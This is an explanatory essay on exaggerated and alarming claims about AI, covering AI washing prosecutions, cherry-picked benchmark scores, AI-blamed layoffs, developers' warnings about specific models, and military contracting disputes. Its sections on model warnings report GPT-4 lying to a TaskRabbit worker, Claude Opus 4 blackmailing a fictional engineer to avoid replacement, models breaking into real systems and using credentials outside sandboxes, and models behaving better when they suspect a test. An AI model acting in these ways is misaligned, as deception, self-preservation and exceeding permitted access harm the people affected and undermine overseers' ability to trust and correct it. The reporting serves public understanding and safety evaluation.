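The executives who warned of extinction had powerful models, but in the same years some businesses sold AI that they did not have. Others had real AI but showed the public only its best results, or announced discoveries before checking them. A company's internal records can show whether it was using AI at all, but to judge a favorable score, an outsider has to know which other scores the company left out.

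### Products without the AI

AI washing means telling customers or investors that a product uses AI when it does not, or uses far less than stated. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers for AI washing. Delphia had said that its clients' data made its AI "smarter", so that it could invest in companies about to "make it big". It paid $225,000 after the SEC (2024) found that it had made such claims between 2019 and 2023 without having the technology. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

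The charges against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, describe a more elaborate deception. Nate promised to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping website, and Saniger told investors that it could do this "without human intervention", apart from unusual cases. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, that the share of purchases the app completed automatically was effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand. Saniger raised more than $40 million, partly because of his claims about AI.

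The indictment also alleges that Saniger knew the real automation rate, which Nate tracked on an internal dashboard. He allegedly restricted access to the dashboard and told people that the data were a trade secret. Investors had asked about automation before investing, but they could infer little from the secrecy, because a company with valuable technology might have given the same reason. Saniger had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so he may have hoped to make the claim true later. An indictment contains only allegations, and he pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

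The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, announced cases against five companies in September 2024. EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) names them as DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine and Rytr. DoNotPay had a working chatbot, which it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC objected that the company had never tested whether the chatbot matched a human lawyer's performance and had hired no lawyers to check its work. The agency did not have to prove that the legal advice was bad. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, write to its past subscribers and stop comparing the chatbot to a human lawyer without evidence. IBM had promoted Watson's cancer advice on similarly weak evidence.

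In May 2026 the FTC accused Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms of falsely claiming that their "Active Listening" service used AI to overhear conversations through phones and other devices and aim advertisements at the speakers. Many people already feared that their devices could do this. According to the complaints, the service used no voice data, and the firms were reselling email lists at a large markup. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, and the agency made the orders final in August (FTC, 2026). The case lends some support to the suspicion that frightening claims about AI can help sell it, at least when the buyers expect to profit and other people bear the harm.

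These cases continued after the change of government in 2025. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, saying that the order burdened AI innovation and that the original complaint had not shown a violation. But that complaint had accused Rytr of selling a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, not of exaggerating what the tool could do. The FTC said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about their AI's capabilities, and it brought the Cox case five months later.

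The SEC's plans are harder to judge. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September, with $1.095 billion in monetary relief, which WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) describes as a continued decline. The totals don't show whether the agency brought fewer cases over false claims about AI. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), a summary of a Reuters interview that named no company. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that the agency's lawyers are looking for companies that don't properly disclose their use of AI.

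Civil penalties of this size are a weak deterrent. Suppose a false claim brings a company $2 million, regulators catch one such claim in four, and the average penalty is $400,000. The expected penalty is then $100,000, a twentieth of the gain. Criminal charges matter more to an executive. Saniger, for example, faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two counts.

### Demonstrations and selected scores

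In December 2023, Google released a six-minute video of Gemini, a real model, in which it appears to watch a person draw a duck and make hand gestures, and to reply aloud immediately. Google had instead given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In one scene, Gemini appears to recognize rock, paper, scissors from the gestures alone, but Google's own blog post revealed that it had shown the model all three gestures together, with a hint that they were part of a game.

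Google disclosed some of this. The video's description said that the company had reduced delays and shortened the answers, and the blog post, published at the same time, gave the prompts. But most viewers probably saw only the video, and Google had a strong reason to impress them, because the public had regarded OpenAI more highly since it released ChatGPT a year earlier. The video misrepresented what Gemini could do in 2023, but by December 2024 Google was offering developers a version that could hold a spoken conversation about live video, roughly as the video had shown.

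A company can achieve a similar effect with test scores by taking a test many times and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena is a popular ranking based on votes from members of the public, who enter a prompt and choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and choose which scores to reveal. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

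Suppose a developer tests two versions that both have a true score of 50, and each is equally likely to score 48 or 52 on the test. At least one of them scores 52 three times out of four, so the higher of the two scores averages 51, even though neither version's true score is above 50. With ten versions, the highest score is almost always 52.

Real scores vary more smoothly. If each version gets 400 votes against an equally good opponent, its share of wins will typically miss the true 50% by about 2.5 percentage points. The best score is then this high on average:

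| Equally good versions tested | Average best share of wins | Apparent lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 51.4% | 10 |
| 10 | 53.8% | 27 |
| 27 | 55.0% | 35 |

Halving the exaggeration would take four times as many votes. Singh and colleagues found a larger effect in their own simulation, where testing ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. Part of such a gain can be real if the versions differ in quality, because private testing also helps a developer find its best one. But the developer then has to release that version to the public. The Llama 4 entry that ranked second on the Arena was an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta had mentioned in its announcement. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

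Frequent testing also gave developers more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. They also found experimentally that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can therefore climb the ranking by learning what Arena voters like, without becoming more useful elsewhere.

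Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI and had complained to the organizers that the Arena showed its model to voters too rarely. They disclosed this, and researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other universities co-wrote the paper. The organizers disputed some of the findings and said that every developer was welcome to submit more models. Their reply addresses the complaint about favouritism better than the one about hidden scores, because a ranking is still misleading if every developer hides bad results.

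The top score in a ranking probably reflects luck as well as ability, even if nobody hides anything. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect of luck on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, found the model that did best on them, and checked how far that score exceeded the same model's score on all 500. They did this 5,000 times and adjusted for the smaller sample. Two of the 173 models tied for first with 79.2%, and they estimated that 0.9 percentage points of that score came from luck.

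That error is small, but so are the margins companies announce. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were under 0.9 points. Each company could truthfully claim the highest score yet, but that was weak evidence that its model was the best. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 models.

A score also depends on the software that presents the task to the model and carries out its answers. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of small interactive games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the result and is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used software adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard software Astra scored 70.3%, less than the 79% that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable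 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

Both of Astra's scores are real, and a customer who plans to run Astra with software designed for it may reasonably care more about the 100%. But Astra's 100% and Fable's 79% come from different setups as well as different models, and Fable might also have scored higher with a setup made for it. Astra's lower score was remarkable too, since the best models had scored under 1% when the test appeared in March.

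Meta's claims for its Muse Wonder models are harder to check. A company can often say that it leads if it chooses the category and date carefully. In its October announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions for its user. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index, in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), and gave Claude Fable 5.2 65. This gap does not refute Meta's claim, because the index covers more than agent tasks, the 44 does not apply to the stronger Muse Wonder Full, and Fable 5.2 came out after Meta's announcement.

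### The Erdős announcements

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, collects on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He had listed the problems as open because he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers in which others had already solved them.

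Weil deleted the post. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. As a competitor, he had an incentive to criticize OpenAI, but Bloom had no model to sell. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that the model had only found existing work and correctly pointed out how hard such searches are. Finding a forgotten proof written in different terminology can save a mathematician weeks, and OpenAI could have announced that ability without exaggerating.

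Nothing suggests that Weil knew the claim was false. Anyone could check it, and Bloom did so almost at once, so a deliberate lie would have been foolish. It seems more likely that OpenAI's staff saw the word "open" on the website and wanted the result to be true so badly that they carelessly posted the claim before asking Bloom.

Seven months later an internal OpenAI model did solve a famous Erdős problem. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed in a plane. He conjectured that this number could grow only very slightly faster than the number of points. The model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with more such pairs than it allows. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

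People who had concluded from the October mistake that language models could only retrieve other people's mathematics were wrong by May. The mistake was good evidence that OpenAI's staff had not checked their claims carefully, and so a reason to ask for proof the next time, but it was much weaker evidence of what the company's next model could do. Companies that exaggerate are often describing something they are trying to build, and AI is advancing fast enough that they sometimes succeed within a year.

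### Layoffs attributed to AI

An employer can also overstate AI's abilities by saying that it has replaced workers. Blaming AI for job cuts makes executives look modern and lets them avoid admitting to problems such as weak sales or excessive hiring. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools let smaller teams do more, and the share price jumped. But Block had more than doubled its staff since 2019 and might have needed to shrink anyway.

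When Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025, its head of human resources explained them in a message to staff by pointing to how fast AI was changing business. Days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told financial analysts that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed them to the company's culture. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025, before selling shares to the public, it began recruiting people for customer service again because quality had suffered. The assistant did handle most customers' chats, but Klarna had overstated how far it could replace people.

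Sam Altman said in February 2026 that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, though he added that AI was also displacing some workers. He has reason both to emphasize and to play down AI's effect on jobs, since OpenAI gains when employers think its models can do a job and loses if voters hold it responsible for unemployment.

Layoff counts that rely on what employers say can't settle the matter. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, recorded AI as the reason for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts in the United States in 2025, or under 5%. That year, New York State began asking employers to state on an official layoff notice whether automation had contributed, and in the first months none said it had. A false answer on an official form is riskier than a boast to investors, so this is evidence against the boasts. But employers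 may also have wanted to avoid blame from politicians.

Payroll records are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's explanation. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. Two months later Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the American labour market as a whole. Both findings can be right, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Neither study covers 2026, when the models became much more capable, so an announcement that was doubtful in 2025 might be accurate now.

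### What independent testing can correct

Outside testers can run every model on the same tasks with the same software and publish all the results. This would have exposed the difference between the two versions of Llama 4, and it did reveal Astra's lower score on the standard setup. But outside results can still mislead if the tester lets companies withdraw bad scores, as Chatbot Arena did. Outside testing is also a poor way to detect a fraud like the one alleged at Nate, because a test purchase would have gone through whether software or a person in the Philippines placed it.

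Even a fair benchmark may be a poor guide to how well a model does ordinary work, which has vaguer instructions and no answer key. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and had people grade the results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch reported that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

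Epoch has had its own conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch admitted in January 2025 that it should have been more open about this. The November test shows no sign of favouring OpenAI, whose model did worse than its main competitor's. The test's larger weakness is that it covers one small organization's tasks, graded by that organization's standards. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and kept their first attempts, but another employer might care less about this lack of originality.

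The models did better at some jobs, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company that let its models grade their own work would probably have reported higher scores than Epoch's human graders gave.

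## Warnings about particular models, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos, 2019–2026

Outsiders can check a company's warning about a particular model, as they can its boasts, but nobody can yet test a forecast that AI may end humanity. After a developer calls a model dangerous, other people soon use it, copy it or build something stronger, which makes the developer's reasons easier to judge.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

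In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI released a version about 8% of the full size and withheld the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to gain time for discussion.

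Many academics called this a publicity stunt. GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published months earlier. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. OpenAI replied that it had never claimed to know GPT-2 was dangerous, only that it couldn't be sure the model was safe, and that it was more worried about text generators in general. Headline writers dropped that distinction, which was easy to do because OpenAI had put both subjects in the same email.

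OpenAI stood to gain from the attention. It ended its GPT-2 announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and five months later Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. Neither fact shows that the worry was false.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), who had helped develop the methods behind such models, considered what OpenAI could achieve by delaying the model's release. He estimated that anyone could train an equivalent in a month for about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. The delay would therefore give the public a couple of months' notice, which he thought worthwhile. But he argued that a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford $100,000, while small groups that might build defences could not. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the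 model.

OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. The half-size version, public since August, scored 6.72, so withholding the full model was no longer achieving much.

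The lack of misuse by November proves little, because the public didn't have the full model until then. But no major harm from GPT-2 came to light afterwards either, and people soon had much better models to misuse. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that were using its newer models to write posts and comments. This was the kind of misuse OpenAI had warned about with GPT-2, though it said none of the operations had gained much of an audience.

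OpenAI now describes its handling of the GPT-2 release less favourably than some of the people who took part. In a 2025 post, it attributed its caution to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that "none of it" rested on that belief. Brundage feared that OpenAI was preparing to treat any concern as alarmist without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though he credited it with teaching the company to release its models gradually. OpenAI has products to release and benefits if its past caution looks excessive, while Brundage has an interest in defending a decision he took part in.

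### GPT-4 and the hired worker

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, abilities and failures, published with the model. OpenAI included GPT-4's system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and one story from it spread widely. GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to block automated programs, so it contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for small jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. In Boing Boing's (2023) retelling, GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot, claimed to have poor eyesight and got the worker to solve the puzzle.

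The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story on American television in 2024 as proof that AI could already manipulate people. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* objected that his version closely followed OpenAI's system card, which left out the prompts and help that people gave the model.

*The TaskRabbit example*, the testers' own account, gives the missing details. The testers, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, had instructed the model to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, the name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher did the clicking and typing because the model had no web browser.

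The worker opened the account without questioning the request. When the model tried to log in and got another CAPTCHA, it planned to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. A researcher deleted that step and added a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one, and asked whether the model was a robot when a second appeared. The worker solved that one too, but the model stopped to leave a five-star review and a 10% tip, and the puzzle had expired by the time it returned to the login page.

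So the researchers came up with the plan, and the model never logged in. But the model produced the lie without being told to deceive the worker. Quanta's explanation is that chatbots produce plausible text, and poor eyesight is a likely reason for a woman called Mary Brown to need help with a picture puzzle. That may well be how the lie arose, but it still deceived the worker.

The researchers also had a good reason to remove obstacles that seemed trivial, since they wanted to know what slightly better models might soon do. The test was useful evidence about models a year or two away, but OpenAI's shortened account made it look like evidence of what GPT-4 could do alone.

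Quanta suspects that companies publish such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy". No law required OpenAI to publish the card, and the story certainly made GPT-4 seem formidable. But the card also reported that testers had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources on its own, which few people repeated. The story came from a nonprofit that had no model to sell, had not expected the attention, and published the transcript that critics now use. Sceptics can get details wrong too. Quanta had to correct its first description of how people had guided the model, and the corrected essay still credits OpenAI's researchers with work that the nonprofit's staff did.

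### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test, Anthropic made the model an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

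Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of attempts even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values, and more often when they implied different values. Anthropic disclosed on the same page that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two choices, blackmail or accepting replacement. Given other options, the model strongly preferred to plead with decision-makers by email.

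The 84% is therefore the chance of blackmail in a situation that Anthropic built to produce it. Estimating how often the model would blackmail real users also requires knowing how often it meets a similar situation in real use, which the test could not measure. Anthropic concluded that the model's worrying behaviour did not amount to a major new risk, partly because the model acted openly and hardly ever behaved this way in ordinary use.

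Headline writers mostly left out the test conditions. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened by saying that the model could blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use" the ability. Ynet's title, *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, was wrong because the target was a fictional engineer at a fictional company. Both outlets explained the fictional setting further down, as newspapers had done with the Army's disclaimers about ENIAC in 1946. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, mentioned the fictional test in the summary under the headline.

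A month later Anthropic published a follow-up study in which it tested 16 models from several developers, as Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment*. Models from every major provider it tested sometimes chose harmful acts such as blackmail. That helped Anthropic commercially, because Claude no longer looked like the only model that would do such things, but competitors could repeat the tests on their own models. The study's language is easier to criticize. Anthropic wrote that the behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning", a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The models did write out such reasoning before they acted, but written reasoning doesn't reliably show what caused the act.

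Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the cases where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested. Suspecting a test made it behave better, which counts against the idea that the models were only playing along with an obvious drama. Claude Opus 4 might still have been following the conventions of fiction.

Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's rivals had been criticized for publishing system cards late or skipping them, which they would have little reason to do if the cards were mainly advertising. Anthropic's card for Opus 4 also contained findings that no advertiser would choose to include. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of the model, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic blamed much of this on the early version's readiness to obey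 harmful instructions, and said it had largely fixed the problem, partly by restoring training data it had accidentally left out. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version, and relied on similar tests of its own when it told customers that this version behaved about as well as other models on the market.

### Claude Mythos Preview and "fear-based marketing"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it publicly because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to selected companies and other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had co-written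 OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement seven years earlier.

Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing" but conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI sold competing models to many of the same customers and would lose business if they thought Anthropic's were better. He has also disagreed with Anthropic on principle. TechRadar quotes him criticizing people so nervous about AI's risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", and contrasts this with Amodei's warning in June that the latest Mythos model could endanger banks and infrastructure.

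Withholding the model cost Anthropic sales, which is evidence that its warning was sincere, but it probably lost less than it appeared to. The large companies that received access were the kind of customer Anthropic most wanted, and a developer short of computing power loses little by restricting a model that is expensive to run.

Critics in a BBC article complained that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates, meaning how often the model reported a flaw that did not exist. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections of code, 100 of which contain a serious flaw, and a model finds 90 of the 100. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 sound sections, it produces 495 false alarms. Only 15% of its 585 reports are then correct, and programmers waste most of their time checking the others. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the sound sections, it produces about 10 false alarms, and 90% of its reports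 are correct.

The complaint was fair, and it is more relevant to the model's value to defenders than to its danger. Attackers can try each supposed flaw and keep the ones that work. A working attack proves that the flaw exists, whatever the model's error rate.

### What happened after the April warning

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview that month. The model was the first to take over the institute's small simulated company network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The result supports Anthropic's claim that the model had abilities earlier ones lacked, but it does not show that the model could have broken into a well-run company, because the simulated network had weak defences and nobody guarding it.

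Other developers soon caught up. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. It still said the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models' cyber abilities as "Critical". Within eight months of Altman's complaint, OpenAI was giving a similar warning about its own models.

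In July Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack, and the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each lost bit halves an attacker's work, so cutting a 128-bit key to 64 bits would make it about 18 billion billion times easier to break.

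Anthropic had an interest in announcing this success, but its word was not the only evidence. HAWK's designers withdrew their proposal the next day, according to PostQuantum.com, though they had every reason to defend it. The attack supports the claim that the model could find weaknesses that specialists had missed. It endangered nobody directly, since HAWK was not yet in use, and it exploited a flaw in a mathematical design, whereas Anthropic's April warning had been about flaws in working software. The Associated Press reported in November that organizations were racing to patch software flaws that AI had found, so many of the reported flaws must have been real.

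Attacks by people using AI agents rose sharply that autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop (November 2026). According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and investigators suspected AI in many of them.

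These attacks confirm the general warning that AI would help intruders, but not that Mythos was the danger. The attackers mostly used either cheap models that anyone can download or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The British centre said their methods were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The April announcement had suggested something more alarming, a flood of attacks through unknown flaws. That hasn't happened, and the public record doesn't yet show whether this is because defenders got early access and fixed the worst flaws or because Anthropic overestimated the danger.

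### Anthropic's reassurance and METR's review

Anthropic also reassures people. In a 2026 risk report, it said that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models. Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims that its developers did not intend. The April warning was about a different danger, mainly what people might do with a model.

Tests that went wrong that summer made the rating harder to accept. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and Anthropic judged that they had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real. In a separate test by the UK institute in July, Claude Mythos 5, a successor to the Preview, submitted malicious code to a real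 software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who was a real person, unlike the engineer in the 2025 blackmail test. The institute found that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center team behind the CAPTCHA test, published a review of Anthropic's claim. METR knew the company's systems fairly well because it had reviewed two earlier risk reports, and one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

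METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

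METR has a reason to stay on good terms with developers because it depends on them for access to such material, so its criticism deserves some extra weight. Its explanation also matters more than its agreement. If good training makes a model safe, a more capable model trained equally well may be safe too. But if a model is safe because it lacks the capability to do great harm, the reassurance lasts only until a stronger model arrives, and in 2026 developers released stronger models every few months.

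In November Anthropic again rated the risk as low for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for testing programs) in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But the UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, as Opus 4 did in 2025, the 3.1% may understate how often it would break the rules in real use.

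## How governments and armed forces reward and punish statements, 2017–2026

Anthropic also sold Claude to the US government. Besides paying an AI company, a government can restrict the company's products and denounce it in public. Governments also make their own claims about AI, such as how much control soldiers keep over it and how close a rival country is to catching up, and they can keep the evidence secret.

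### Promises about military work

In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Google normally advertised its AI, but it joined the project that September without announcing it. Fei-Fei Li, then chief AI scientist of Google's cloud business, advised colleagues in an email to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" when they publicized the deal, because she thought weaponized AI would be "red meat to the media".

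The New York Times published the email in May 2018. By then about 4,000 Google employees had signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen had resigned. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff the contract was worth $9 million. But internal emails that The Intercept obtained showed Google's sales team expected the work to grow from $15 million to $250 million a year.

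In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published a pledge not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms, though Google would still do other military work. The pledge pleased employees who were hard to replace, but it may have cost Google some business. That October the company stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might conflict with its principles. Google also lacked some required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

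Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, justified the decision by saying that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, so he may have changed his mind. Google's incentives had also changed, because its competitors were seeking defence work and its employees had less power to stop Google from doing the same. In 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

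OpenAI had already moved in the same direction. Until January 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI deleted those words without drawing attention to the change, but The Intercept noticed. OpenAI said it still banned using its models to develop weapons or harm people, but wanted to allow work such as cybersecurity research for the Pentagon. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. A company gives up little by making a promise like this if it can later delete it without penalty.

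### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin described what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a person deciding to. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, since it could neither see nor block what the Pentagon asked Claude.

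In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with Americans' data. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

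Pete Hegseth, the Trump administration's Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no other supplier had raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep sabotaged or compromised products out of military systems. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

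Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

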